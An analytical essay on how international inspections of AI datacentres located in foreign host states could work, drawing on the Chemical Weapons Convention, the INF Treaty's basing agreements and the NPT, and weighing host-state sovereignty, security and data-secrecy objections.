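# Offshore datacentres, host-state sovereignty and the power to refuse international inspection

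## Offshore datacentres, inspection and consent: the background

An offshore datacentre is a datacentre outside the territory of the state whose company or government controls it. Most are ordinary buildings in friendly countries, though the term can also refer more narrowly to datacentres at sea or in orbit. If states ever agree to limit what large AI datacentres may do, inspectors will have to visit them to check compliance. The host state, where the datacentre stands, can then keep the inspectors out. It may have a legal right to do so, or it may simply control the visas, the roads and the gate. An inspection veto is any power, in law or in practice, by which one state can prevent an inspection or make it useless. Nuclear, chemical and missile treaties have all had to deal with such vetoes. AI datacentres add a complication because ownership, hardware, customers and land often belong to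 different countries.

### What an AI datacentre is

An AI datacentre is a large hall, or a campus of halls, full of specialised chips that a fast internal network joins into one machine. The site also needs cooling plant, transformers and generators to keep working. The chips do two main kinds of work: training, which produces a new AI model by running very large amounts of data through it, and inference, which runs a finished model to answer users' queries. The industry calls the capacity to do either "compute". Analysts measure it in arithmetical operations, or in "H100-equivalents", the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same performance. They usually describe the size of a site by its electrical power, in megawatts (MW) or gigawatts (GW).

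OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, received its first Nvidia chips in June 2025 and by December was running about 100,000 of them on more than 200 MW, according to Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) in *The Compute Coalition*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment. They value a typical 100 MW American datacentre at roughly $10 billion over its life, and regard that size as too small to train the most advanced models.

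### Why companies build abroad

How soon a datacentre can get electricity seems to matter more than the price of that electricity, which is the usual explanation for building abroad. Phillips-Robins and colleagues modelled the same 100 MW datacentre in ten countries. In the United States, a one-year delay reduced its life-cycle value by about $550 million, compared with $441 million for a doubling of electricity prices and $338 million for the loss of typical state tax incentives. Differences in land and labour costs matter little because chips make up most of the total cost and are priced similarly everywhere. The average time from project approval to running chips was about 22 months in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and 24 in the United States, with Germany the slowest of the ten. An extra year's delay would move the United States from first to fifth in the study's ranking, behind the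 UAE, Finland, Canada and India. Phillips-Robins and colleagues call their conclusions tentative, since much of the relevant data is proprietary, and their UAE estimate excludes any delay from the war in Iran.

Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) describes American counties that have already imposed moratoriums on new datacentres, and bills that would impose them statewide. In *If America Doesn’t Want Data Centers, Where Will They Go?*, Barnes (2026) thinks hostility among voters of both parties may turn the large technology companies towards Latin America.

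The need for capital also encourages developers to build offshore. Several leading AI developers depend on private investors, and the sovereign wealth funds of the UAE and Saudi Arabia have invested in AI infrastructure. Closeness to users also matters, but mainly for inference, where distance delays responses. Brookings points out that training is far less tied to a location. If a future treaty limited training, a developer could therefore move the restricted work to a country that had not joined, and its customers would not notice.

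### Where the computing capacity is

The United States holds most of the world's AI compute. *Geopolitics of AI*, a page of estimates from the research group Epoch AI, puts the American share of all AI compute installed since 2022 at 72 per cent and the Chinese share at about 10 per cent, including chips that China makes itself. All other countries together hold less than a fifth. The gap is widening. According to *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the same research, the American share of new capacity reached 78 per cent in the first half of 2026. The European Union had less than 5 per cent of high-performance AI compute in 2025, according to the Carnegie study. Estimates for China deserve some caution. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its own count of Chinese clusters as a lower bound because so little information about them is public.

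The Gulf stands out among foreign sites. In May 2025 the American and Emirati governments announced a 5 GW campus in Abu Dhabi and an arrangement for the UAE to import 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year, according to CNAS's *Global Compute and National Security* (2025). At full size the campus could draw power equal to a quarter of the UAE's current demand, according to Zanon (2026), in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*. Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus* reports that two buildings are finished so far and will supply the first 200 MW once engineers have tested and started them up. Saudi Arabia also signed deals in May 2025, worth over $80 billion in cross-border AI investment, and Alexander (2026), in *Gulf States Retain Advantages in the AI Race Despite War*, counts Qatar among the states with large projects. Iranian drones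 damaged three Amazon datacentre facilities in the region in March 2026, which has made the Gulf's attractions look less certain.

Elsewhere the plans are mostly smaller. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* lists planned sites of several hundred megawatts in Australia, Malaysia and Japan, and the Carnegie study mentions gigawatt-scale projects in France and Australia. If an inspection regime began tomorrow, most inspections would therefore take place in the United States and China. Offshore sites would be a minority of the total, but a large enough one to hold a prohibited training run.

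### Four states and one campus

Suppose a one-gigawatt AI campus stands in state H. At Abilene's ratio of chips to power, it would hold about half a million chips. A company from state O owns and runs the campus. The chips needed an export licence from state S. A developer from state D rents the capacity to train and run its models. Each of the four states has a different kind of leverage over the campus.

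| State | Tie to the campus | What it controls by itself |
|---|---|---|
| H, the host state | The campus stands on its territory | Entry to the country and the site, permits, grid power, police, courts |
| O, the operating state | Home of the company that owns and runs the campus | Orders to that company, including orders to hand over records |
| S, the supplier state | Its export licence covers the chips | Whether further chips arrive, and on what conditions |
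| D, the developer's state | Home of the firm that rents the capacity | Orders to the developer about what it may train and must report |

In practice, one state often fills more than one of these roles. O and S are frequently both the United States, because American firms dominate both the ownership and the design of AI hardware. Epoch AI estimates that five of them (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and Nvidia chips supply over 60 per cent of the total, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. At the Abu Dhabi campus, the host is also the builder's home state, because Khazna, a subsidiary of the Emirati group G42, is putting up the buildings, but the chips depend on American permission.

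The best evidence on how often H and O differ comes from *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026). The researchers collected public information on 775 existing and planned datacentre projects in 123 countries outside the United States, and recorded each operator's nationality. American companies operated 18 per cent of the projects but 48 per cent by investment value, and 56 per cent by value among projects with a reported AI use. Chinese companies operated 5 per cent by value, which the researchers think is too low. The data stop in the third quarter of 2024, before the Gulf deals, and the researchers could not identify an operator for projects worth 36 per cent of the total. Still, the data suggest that American companies run about half of the significant capacity outside American territory.

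In *AI supply chain country report*, Liu and Turobov (2026) distinguish between the territory where a firm has its headquarters and the territory where it operates, and conclude that neither connection alone gives a government control. Of the positions in the AI supply chain that they record, Switzerland has nine through companies based there and one through activity on its soil. Vietnam has one through its own firms and four through what foreign and local firms do on its territory. Similarly, state O may have a great deal of influence over the company but none over physical access to the campus.

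State D can be politically at odds with the other states involved. For example, Epoch AI explained that the American export rules of April 2026 generally let a Chinese developer rent computing capacity outside China, subject to restrictions on use and checks against sanctions lists. A campus equipped with American chips, in a country friendly to the United States, may therefore run computing work for a firm under the Chinese government's authority.

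### What inspectors would want to find out

An inspection of the campus in H would have to establish how many chips it holds, whether large training runs have taken place on them, and whether there is more capacity that nobody declared. A rough formula connects the three:

training compute ≈ number of chips × peak speed of each chip × share of that peak achieved × running time

An H100-class chip performs about 10^15 operations per second at its peak. Running at 40 per cent of peak for 90 days (about 7.8 million seconds), 100,000 of these chips would perform roughly 3 × 10^26 operations. The campus in H could do this using a fraction of its halls.

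Counting the chips therefore gives inspectors an upper limit on the computing the site could have done. They would also need to identify the chip models, because performance varies so much between them. 何 reports that China has about 18 per cent of the world's AI chips but only about 10 per cent of the computing performance, because it relies on weaker types. Meters on the power supply offer a cross-check, as a hall cannot run more chips than its electricity allows.

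It is harder to establish what the chips have been doing. The same hardware can answer customers' queries one month and train a new model the next, and a visitor would see little difference. Inspectors would have to reconstruct past use from records of which customer had which chips, for how long, and how much traffic passed between the chips. Outsiders cannot settle the question from general knowledge of the industry. Brookings notes that the International Energy Agency sees a decisive shift of energy use from training to inference, while a study by the Electric Power Research Institute and Epoch AI found the trend unclear. The operator from state O and the developer from state D hold the useful records, and Richardson and colleagues take up an earlier proposal that operators should keep records and verify what their customers have promised. Inspectors may be able to obtain records held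 at a company's headquarters without H's help, but they would need that help to check the records against the machines.

The trade in smuggled chips suggests that undeclared capacity is a realistic worry. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000, or about a third of all Chinese compute. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) gives a figure of more than 1.5 GW of restricted Nvidia chips, one and a half times the power of the campus in H. Trade statistics also show signs of this smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. In October 2026 Malaysian authorities stopped a $12.2 million shipment of AI servers declared as electric components (Fortune, *Malaysia intercepted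 $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips*, 2026).

A gigawatt campus is very difficult to hide, but smaller sites are easier to hide and hold most of the capacity. The world's 60 or so largest AI datacentres, running or under construction, amount to about 27 per cent of deployed AI compute, according to *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026). Even if inspectors counted every chip on a declared campus, they would not know whether there was an undeclared datacentre elsewhere in H. To rule that out, they would need access to other places in H, so H would have to consent to much more than the inspection of one site.

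### Territory, consent and treaty membership

International law separates a state's power to make rules from its power to enforce them on the ground. Several states may make rules for the same datacentre. H may do so because the conduct takes place on its territory, and O because the company is its national. Richardson and colleagues call the company's nationality a "jurisdictional hook". The United States and China both have laws that oblige their companies to hand over data wherever they store it. But a state may not send its police, regulators or inspectors to exercise official powers on another state's territory without that state's consent. The Permanent Court of International Justice, the predecessor of the International Court of Justice, laid down this rule in the *Lotus* case of 1927. O can therefore order its company to produce the campus's records and punish it at home if it refuses,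 but O's officials cannot force their way into the site in H. Officials of an international organisation cannot do so either, because their authority on the site comes from the consent of states.

States usually give that consent by treaty. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties of 1969 contains the basic rules, which even states that never joined it, including the United States, largely accept as custom. Under Article 34, a treaty creates neither obligations nor rights for a third state without that state's consent. If O, S and D join an AI treaty and H does not, H can lawfully refuse entry to the inspectors, though the other three may be in difficulty if they promised each other that the campus would be open.

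Under Article 27, a state that has joined a treaty may not invoke its domestic law to justify failing to perform it. Suppose H has accepted inspections but then turns the inspectors away because its statute on commercial secrets forbids outsiders to see a customer's equipment. The statute may bind the guard at the gate, but it does not excuse H towards the other parties, and H must change the law or answer for the breach. States can avoid this conflict by writing protection for secrets into the treaty before anybody signs.

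Whether H can lawfully refuse an inspection depends on when it gives its consent. If H joins a treaty that obliges it to admit inspectors whenever they come under the agreed procedure, a later refusal is a breach, and the other parties can respond to it as one. If H instead agrees to each visit separately, it can lawfully refuse without explanation. Many arrangements fall between these two, with the state accepting inspection in principle but keeping a say over the individual inspectors, the date or the rooms. The United Nations Security Council can also impose binding duties on member states that object, since they accepted its authority when they joined the UN, but any of its five permanent members can block such a decision.

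A host state can physically keep inspectors out whether or not it has promised them access. If it consented in advance, however, refusing is a breach to which others may respond. Sometimes the refusal is also informative, because a state with a duty to admit inspectors has to explain why it kept them out.

### Inspection duties that exist today

No treaty known to be in force in December 2026 requires a state to admit international inspectors to an AI datacentre, and no international body has a standing right to enter one. The Council of Europe's framework convention on AI, which opened for signature in 2024, relies on national oversight and reports from its parties, and creates no inspectorate. Inspection treaties have been proposed but not adopted.

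The existing duties are national or contractual. H's authorities can enter the campus under H's own law, as they can enter any factory, and whatever they find belongs to H. State S may attach conditions to its chip licences, including visits by its officials, but those visits need H's agreement because they take place on H's territory. The company from O may also invite outside experts, provided that H lets them into the country. H could therefore currently refuse an international team access to the campus without breaching any AI treaty.

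## Who owes inspectors access when a facility stands in another state

Any inspection treaty for AI datacentres would have to settle which government owes inspectors access when a facility stands in one country and belongs to a company from another. The treaty can place that duty on the host state, the company's home state or both. If the text is vague, each state can tell inspectors that the other is responsible.

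Two older agreements dealt with this problem in detail. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has general rules for facilities on foreign soil. In 1987 the United States and five European allies made a more specific agreement that let Soviet inspectors onto American missile bases in Western Europe.

### Host state and inspected state

The Chemical Weapons Convention uses "host state" more narrowly than ordinary usage does. The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* (the Verification Annex) defines a "Host State" as one whose territory contains "facilities or areas of another State, Party to this Convention" that are subject to inspection. The state that has the facility must therefore be a member of the Convention, but the host need not be. A state with only its own facilities on its territory is not a host state in this sense.

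The "Inspected State Party" is the member that owes inspectors access. Normally this is the member on whose territory the inspection happens, or the one with jurisdiction or control over the place inspected. If a member's facility stands in another state, called the host state, the member with the facility is the inspected state. Italy is therefore the inspected state when inspectors visit a chemical plant in Italy, where there is no host state, and when they visit an Italian government depot in another country, which is the host. The rules on conducting inspections treat the inspected state and the host as separate states with different duties, although the definition, read literally, could also cover the host because the inspection happens on its territory.

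The inspected state also has rights. The *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Convention*, a US government legal commentary on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, explains that the inspected state's representatives may observe all the inspectors' work, and that the state can ask for copies of the information gathered about its facility and add comments to the final report. The host state receives notice of the visit and may, where appropriate, provide escorts. If an AI treaty followed this pattern, its choice of inspected state would also decide which government received a copy of what the inspectors recorded about the chips and customers at the campus. A company from O might object strongly to H having that copy.

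### Three combinations of owner and territory

Paragraphs 19 to 21 of Part II of the same *Annex on Implementation and Verification* deal with facilities abroad. Suppose a datacentre treaty copied them and O's government, not a company, owned the campus in H.

If O and H are both members, paragraph 19 makes O responsible for fulfilling the obligations of the inspection. H must "facilitate the inspection" and provide the support the team needs to work promptly and effectively. Both states must have accepted the individual inspectors, and both receive notice of the visit at the same time. They must ensure that the team enters the country immediately, and help it reach the site within 12 hours of arriving at the point of entry. Any other member whose territory the team must cross has to facilitate the transit. H would breach its own duty if it held the team at the airport. O could not easily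 excuse itself either, because paragraph 19 has no exception for an uncooperative host.

Paragraph 20 applies if O is a member and H is not. H owes the inspectors nothing, but O must take "all necessary measures" to ensure that inspections can go ahead and that H accepts the inspectors. If O still cannot ensure access, it has to demonstrate that it took all those measures. The commentary on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site notes that the Convention can oblige only its members to grant inspectors diplomatic immunity, so they may have none on H's territory. O would have to ask H for it on their behalf.

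Paragraph 21 covers the reverse situation, in which H is a member but the site is under the jurisdiction or control of O, a non-member, as with a non-member's military base on a member's soil. H must take all the measures that the Annex would require of an inspected state and a host state together. If it fails to ensure access, it must demonstrate that it took them. H is formally neither a host state nor an inspected state, because the first definition requires the facility to belong to a member and the second expressly excludes a state in H's position.

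The weaker duty in paragraph 21 does not apply to H's own facilities. H therefore could not put its own laboratory inside O's base and then use O's control of entry as an excuse for not giving inspectors access.

### What "all necessary measures" requires

Lawyers distinguish between a duty to achieve a result and a duty to make an effort. A state that has guaranteed access breaches its duty whenever inspectors fail to get in. Under paragraphs 20 and 21, however, a state can comply with the treaty even if inspectors fail to get in, provided that it did everything necessary and can prove it.

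The duty to demonstrate puts the burden of proof on the state that failed. O might produce its diplomatic notes to H, a draft access agreement and an offer to pay H's costs. But the Annex does not list the measures or set a test for when a state has done enough. One could argue that "all" includes closing the facility or bringing it home, which O can do whatever H decides. O would reply that the duty is to seek access to the facility, not to give it up, and the text allows either reading.

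If O makes a convincing case, the inspectors may learn nothing about the site even though no state has broken the treaty, because H never joined it and O did what it promised.

A reasonable argument for the weaker duty is that O cannot give orders to H, and governments may be reluctant to join a treaty that makes them liable for a foreign government's decision. But O chose to build there, and a strict duty would give it a reason to obtain H's written consent before construction, when H still wants the investment and O has much less to lose by walking away.

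### Foreign companies and the state where they build

Paragraphs 19 and 20 apply to facilities of a state, such as military bases. A private company's plant normally falls outside them, and the state where it stands is responsible for it.

According to the commentary on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, the negotiators could not agree whether a state "controls" a chemical agent developed in another member state by a company that the first state partly owns. The law on when a state has jurisdiction over, or control of, a place was more settled, so they tied both jurisdiction and control to places. A member is responsible for everything the treaty covers in places under its legal or physical control, whoever owns it, and for anything covered that it owns or possesses elsewhere. According to the commentary, the places under a state's control include its military and government facilities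 abroad and any territory it occupies.

A French company's chemical plant in Brazil is thus Brazil's responsibility. Brazil declares the plant, admits the inspectors and has the rights of the inspected state. France has no role in the visit. The Convention obliges members to apply their criminal law to their nationals anywhere in the world, but only to natural persons, so France's duty covers a French engineer at the plant but not the company. The commentary is one government's interpretation and does not bind other members, but the definitions in the Annex support it. They identify the inspected state by the territory where the inspection happens, with an exception only for facilities that belong to another state.

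For most AI campuses, this would make H, not O, the inspected state. Companies partly owned by governments would still be difficult to deal with, as they were for the chemical negotiators. Because sovereign wealth funds are among the investors, a treaty would have to specify how large a stake makes a datacentre a facility of the state.

### Soviet inspectors at American bases

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed on 8 December 1987, eliminated their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 km. According to Richter's *Implementing the INF-Treaty*, all nine American operating bases for these missiles were in Western Europe, along with three support facilities. The Soviet Union therefore needed a third government's consent to inspect any deployed American missile.

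The Soviet Union had wanted a multilateral treaty that would also oblige West Germany to scrap its own Pershing IA missiles, but the United States insisted on a bilateral one. The allies (Belgium, West Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Britain) gave their consent in a separate agreement, which they signed with the United States in Brussels three days after the main treaty. The Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Agreement among the United States of America and the Kingdom of Belgium* (1991) contains the full text. The agreement entered into force with the INF Treaty on 1 June 1988 and lasted 13 years, as long as the inspections did.

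The allies agreed in advance to every inspection that followed the agreed procedure, so no ally had to decide afresh each time whether to admit a team. For a short-notice inspection, the two texts together produced this timetable:

| Step | Who acted | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of an inspection | The Soviet Union told the United States, which told the ally immediately | At least 16 hours before the team landed |
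| Approval of the flight | The ally | Within 90 minutes of hearing from the United States that the Soviet side had filed a flight plan |
| Choice of site | The Soviet team | Between 4 and 24 hours after landing |
| Halt to movements of missiles and equipment out of the site | The United States | Within one hour of the team's choice |
| Arrival at the site | The ally and the United States | Within nine hours of the team's choice |
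| Inspection | The Soviet team | 24 hours, with up to eight more by agreement |

The ally was required to approve the flight but could change its route, and it also chose the team's route on the ground. At least an hour before the team left the airport, the United States had to tell the ally which base the team had chosen, so the ally might have very little warning.

An ally could object to an inspector only if the person had committed a crime in, or been expelled from, the United States or the ally's own territory, and it had to object within 15 days of receiving the list of names. The United States would then use its own right under the INF Treaty to block that person. Otherwise, the ally had to issue a visa within 25 days. By comparison, a member of the Chemical Weapons Convention can reject a proposed inspector without giving a reason. If an ally later found that an inspector had broken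 the rules on its territory, it could have the inspector disqualified, again through the United States.

The allies did not become parties to the INF Treaty. Under the text published by the Foreign and Commonwealth Office, they took on only the obligations they expressly accepted, and the United States remained "fully responsible towards the Soviet Union" for its facilities on their soil. If Belgium had closed the road to a base, the Soviet Union could have held the United States responsible under the INF Treaty, and the United States could have held Belgium to the Brussels agreement. Britain also exchanged notes on inspection rights directly with the Soviet Union.

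In return, the allies gained some influence over a treaty they had not joined. The United States could not propose or accept any change to the inspection provisions that directly affected the allies' rights, interests or obligations unless they expressly agreed. It also promised to use its treaty rights to protect their rights whenever they asked.

### How well the arrangement worked

The United States carried out 851 inspections under the INF Treaty across all countries and all 13 years, and the Soviet Union and its successor states carried out 540, according to the State Department's *Fact Sheet* (2001). Richter reports that the German armed forces' verification centre counted 74 inspections at 12 sites in Germany between 1989 and 1998, including American visits to former Soviet bases, which became Germany's concern after unification in 1990.

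Soviet inspectors made five visits to Britain up to November 1990 and carried out eight inspections, four at RAF Greenham Common and four at RAF Molesworth, according to a defence minister's answer in Hansard (1990). In an earlier answer, in Hansard (1989), the same minister said the system was working satisfactorily. The two answers give different months for the first visit, July and August 1988. The first Soviet short-notice inspection under the treaty also began on an ally's territory, when a ten-person team landed near Frankfurt in September 1988 and announced its intention to inspect, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets, Adhering to INF Treaty, Make Surprise Tour of U.S. Base*.

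A quota protected the hosts from excessive visits. Each superpower could make 20 short-notice inspections a year for the first three years, 15 for the next five and ten for the last five, or 185 in all. The British government explained in Hansard (1988) that neither could use more than half of a year's allocation in any one country, so Britain faced at most ten such visits a year. The government also told Parliament that inspections would take place with its "full knowledge, consent and co-operation" and that British escorts would stay with the Soviet teams throughout.

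The Soviet Union made separate agreements with East Germany and Czechoslovakia, where it had missile bases. An official American history on the website of the Federation of American Scientists describes an inspection of the former Soviet base at Hranice, in Czechoslovakia, in July 1988. Czechoslovak officials and Soviet escorts accompanied the American team. A Czechoslovak army unit had by then taken over the barracks, and the inspectors also made random checks on that unit's vehicles and equipment. A host state that agrees to the inspection of a foreign facility may therefore have its own property inspected too.

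Richter found no major problems with the short-notice inspections throughout the period, though the host countries had to set up new units in their armed forces and ministries to handle them. This is good evidence that advance consent can work, at least between allies, but much weaker evidence about a reluctant host, because all five governments wanted the missiles gone and relied on the United States for their defence. The inspections also covered a few listed bases that the American military ran itself, and an operating state has less control over a private company's datacentre.

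The INF arrangement also did not cover anything the host states owned. West Germany chose to destroy its Pershing IA missiles, and INF inspectors did not verify their destruction. Responsibility under the INF Treaty depended on who owned the missiles, whereas under the Chemical Weapons Convention it depends mainly on where the facility is.

A datacentre treaty meant to last for decades would need a rule for territory that passes from one state to another. When the Soviet Union dissolved in 1991, six of the new states with former missile sites became parties to the INF Treaty. The Baltic states also had former sites, but they did not count as successors of the Soviet Union and stayed outside the treaty.

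### "Territory, jurisdiction or control"

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 uses broader wording. Under Article III, a member without nuclear weapons must accept safeguards on nuclear material in all its peaceful nuclear activities, whether they are within its territory, under its jurisdiction, or carried out "under its control anywhere". Safeguards are the checks the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to verify that nobody diverts the material to weapons. The IAEA's standard agreements with these members repeat the treaty's wording on territory, jurisdiction and control.

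Any one of the three connections is enough, so a plant in H under O's control could in principle come under H's safeguards agreement because of where it is and under O's because of who controls it. In practice, the agreement of the state where the plant stands usually applies. For example, a subsidiary of the Russian state company Rosatom owns the Akkuyu nuclear power station on the Turkish coast, but the IAEA has access to the nuclear material there under Turkey's safeguards agreement. Russia, as a recognised nuclear-weapon state, has no comparable duty to open its nuclear plants.

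Under the IAEA's standard agreement, a state that exports nuclear material remains responsible for it until the importing state takes over, which must happen by the time the material reaches its destination. A datacentre treaty could apply the same rule to shipments of chips, so that one member state always had to account for them.

The words "under its control anywhere" do not clearly make O answerable for its companies' campuses abroad, because the Non-Proliferation Treaty does not define control and governments have reason to resist such a broad reading. Under that reading, the United States would have to answer for American companies' datacentres in dozens of countries. The negotiators of the Chemical Weapons Convention could not agree even on whether a state controls a company it partly owns. The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site commentary contrasts their solution with the Biological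 Weapons Convention of 1972, which applies "jurisdiction or control" to the weapons themselves and so leaves more room for dispute.

If a datacentre treaty used the nuclear formula, it would need to define control. It could treat a company as under state O's control if the company is headquartered there or if O's government owns most of its shares. Under either definition, O would answer to the other members if inspectors could not get in, but inspectors would still need the consent of the host state, H, to enter. Ships and satellites raise separate questions because no host state's land is involved.

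### Who owes access to the campus in H

The table applies the Chemical Weapons Convention's rules to the gigawatt campus in H. It separates a campus owned by a company from one owned by O's government because the Convention treats them differently.

| Members of the treaty | A company from O owns the campus | O's government owns the campus |
|---|---|---|
| Both H and O | H owes access | O owes access, and H must facilitate it |
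| H only | H owes access | H must take all necessary measures, and prove it if access fails |
| O only | Nobody owes access | O must take all necessary measures, and prove it if access fails; H owes nothing |
| Neither | Nobody owes access | Nobody owes access |

The entry for H alone and O's government is for a site under O's jurisdiction or control, such as a military base. If O's government had only bought an ordinary commercial building, H would probably owe full access. A data embassy, which a host state agrees to protect from its own authorities, could fit either case, depending on the terms of the agreement.

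The most troubling case is when O has joined the treaty, H has not, and a company owns the campus. O's government may have supported the treaty sincerely and have plenty of influence over the company, yet nobody would be obliged to let the inspectors in. American companies run so much of the capacity outside the United States that, even if Washington joined, access to a large share of it would depend on dozens of other governments joining too.

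Whether S, the supplier state, and D, the developer's state, are members does not change the table. Either could put pressure on H or on its own companies, but the Convention's access rules impose duties only on the state where a site stands and the state whose facility it is. If the UAE stayed out of the Convention, American membership as the supplier state would not create a duty to admit inspectors to the Abu Dhabi campus, because the UAE is both the host and the builder's home state.

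The 1987 agreement suggests one way to deal with a host outside the treaty. All five allies were outside it, but inspectors still had access because each ally had made a binding commitment to the United States to admit them. O could make a similar agreement with H before its companies build there. The treaty would first have to make O responsible for its companies' campuses, as the United States was for its bases, because otherwise O would have little legal reason to seek such an agreement.

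A treaty could also make both states fully responsible. The Chemical Weapons Convention does this for chemical weapons that one member abandoned on another member's territory. According to the commentary on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, each state has a separate and complete duty to destroy them, whatever the other does, although the state that abandoned them must provide the money and technical help. If H and O both owed full access to a campus, neither could use the other's inaction as an excuse. However, a member does not have to destroy weapons it abandoned on a non-member's territory unless the place is still under its jurisdiction or control, as a military base would be.

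## The sovereignty claims a host state can make, and how strong they are

A host state that turns inspectors away can cite its authority over its own territory, national security, the secrets of companies on the site, unequal treatment, or the immunity of government property. All five arguments have some force while the state is outside any inspection treaty, and most have much less once it has joined one. The state may also have promised another government that nobody will enter part of the campus, and would have to break that promise to let inspectors into that part.

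### Territorial authority and non-intervention

H's simplest argument is that the campus stands on its land. Article 2 of the UN Charter recognises the sovereign equality of member states and forbids the UN to intervene in matters "essentially within the domestic jurisdiction of any state", except through Security Council enforcement measures. In the *Nicaragua* case of 1986, the International Court of Justice held that a state may not coerce another over matters the other is free to decide, such as its economic system. The Court also found that international law limits a state's armaments only by rules that the state has accepted. It would be odd if the law restricted computing power more tightly than weapons. If no treaty binds H, it can decide how much capacity to host and who may inspect it.

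However, the rule against intervention does not protect H from every kind of pressure. In the same judgment, the Court did not regard an American trade embargo, or a 90 per cent cut in Nicaragua's sugar quota, as a breach of that rule. State S could therefore probably stop selling chips to H until H admitted inspectors. It would first need to check its treaty commitments to H, because the Court found that the embargo breached a friendship treaty between the United States and Nicaragua.

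Once H has joined an inspection treaty, the territorial argument has very little legal force. In 1921 Germany refused to let the steamship *Wimbledon*, which was carrying munitions to Poland, through the Kiel Canal. The canal was on German soil, but the Treaty of Versailles required Germany to keep it open. Germany argued that the treaty could not deprive it of its rights as a neutral state. The Permanent Court of International Justice rejected this argument in 1923, reasoning that the ability to make binding agreements is part of sovereignty. The judges accepted that a limit on sovereignty may have to be read narrowly where the text is unclear, so H would benefit from vague drafting.

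### National security and the fear of helping an attacker

H can also argue that inspection would endanger it. An inspector's notes might record where the transformers are and who the customers are, and an enemy who obtained the notes could use them to choose targets. Governments have some reason to worry about this. In the 1990s, American intelligence used UN weapons inspections to eavesdrop on the Iraqi government, and Iran has accused the IAEA of helping the countries that bombed it.

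The Iranian strikes on Amazon's datacentres in March 2026 are a partial test of this fear. Amazon said that drones had "directly struck" two sites in the UAE and that a drone landing nearby had damaged a third in Bahrain (Chan 2026, *Iran’s revenge*). Fortune (2026) called the attack probably the first deliberate use of air strikes on datacentres in a conflict. It is less certain that Iran meant to hit the Bahraini site. Iran's Fars news agency insisted that it did, but Desmarais (2026), in *‘Enemy technology infrastructure’*, attributes the damage to debris from another attack.

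No inspection regime covered these buildings, so Iran must have found them without inspectors' data, which was probably not difficult. Mike Chapple, who teaches information technology at the University of Notre Dame, described such datacentres to Chan as massive and hard to hide. A gigawatt campus with its own substation is even more conspicuous, so H cannot plausibly object that inspectors would give away the campus's location.

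Information about what happens inside a datacentre is more sensitive. Later in March the Iranian news agency Tasnim, which has ties to the Revolutionary Guards, published a list of about 30 American technology sites in the region as possible targets. According to Desmarais, Tasnim chose most of them because they develop AI or coordinate cloud services, and four offices because they allegedly provide infrastructure for military entities. The Guards had earlier explained the strikes on Amazon as an attempt to identify the role of its datacentres in supporting enemy military and intelligence work. Fortune notes that the American military uses Amazon's cloud, though it is not known whether the strikes affected its work. The Guards' explanation suggests that Iran did not know exactly what ran in the datacentres, so a record of which customer used which hall would have been valuable to it.

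Engineering plans could be just as useful to an attacker. Chapple explained that Amazon can usually lose one datacentre without much trouble because others in the same zone take over, but losing several could leave too little capacity. Drawings that showed which buildings back each other up would tell an attacker which ones to hit together. H's security argument is therefore much stronger for customer records and plans than for the site's address or the number of chips. But inspectors need some of the customer records to work out what the chips have been used for.

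The danger to host states is real and can last for months. On 30 April, Amazon was still saying that its UAE region could not reliably support customers' applications, according to w.media's *Iran targets Amazon Web Services data center in Bahrain*. The Guards later claimed to have destroyed an Amazon datacentre in Bahrain, but NDTV found no comment from the company or the Bahraini authorities. ICTbusiness reports that satellite images show damage at two Bahraini facilities, one of which hosts Amazon equipment. The Guards also named 18 companies as targets, of which G42, the Emirati group behind the Abu Dhabi campus, is apparently the only one that is not American (Capacity, 2026). But a host accepts much of this danger when it lets a company with military customers build on its land, whether or not inspectors visit.

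If H has joined a treaty, it can refuse inspection on security grounds only as far as the text and general law allow. Some treaties let a party withhold whatever it considers harmful to its essential interests. Even then the state must act in good faith, as the International Court of Justice held in 2008, when Djibouti challenged France's refusal to hand over a judicial file. The Court found France in breach because it had not given its reasons for refusing. If the treaty has no such exception, H could plead necessity. This plea excuses a breach only if the breach is the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril, and only while the peril lasts. H could probably defend keeping inspectors away for some weeks during a drone campaign, but it would struggle to defend doing so long after the fighting had stopped.

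### Commercial secrets and laws against disclosing data

A datacentre holds secrets that belong to several companies. The most valuable are usually a model's weights, the file of numbers that training produces. Anyone who copied the weights and had suitable chips could run the model without paying to train it. Customers may also keep medical, financial or government records on the same machines. H can argue that it promised investors their data would be safe there, and that the developer from D will move to a country without inspectors if H breaks that promise.

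The host state's secrecy argument is reasonable, but most of the secrets belong to others, who may be willing to disclose them on terms the host state would not have chosen. The developer might even worry more about the host state than about the inspectors, if the treaty gave the host state a copy of the inspectors' records.

Some states restrict foreign access to data by law. Article 36 of China's Data Security Law, in force since September 2021, forbids organisations and individuals in China to give data stored there to foreign judicial or law enforcement bodies without the approval of the Chinese authorities. In serious cases, a company that disobeys can be fined up to 5 million yuan and lose its licence. A datacentre operator in Shanghai might therefore have good reason to withhold its records until Beijing approved.

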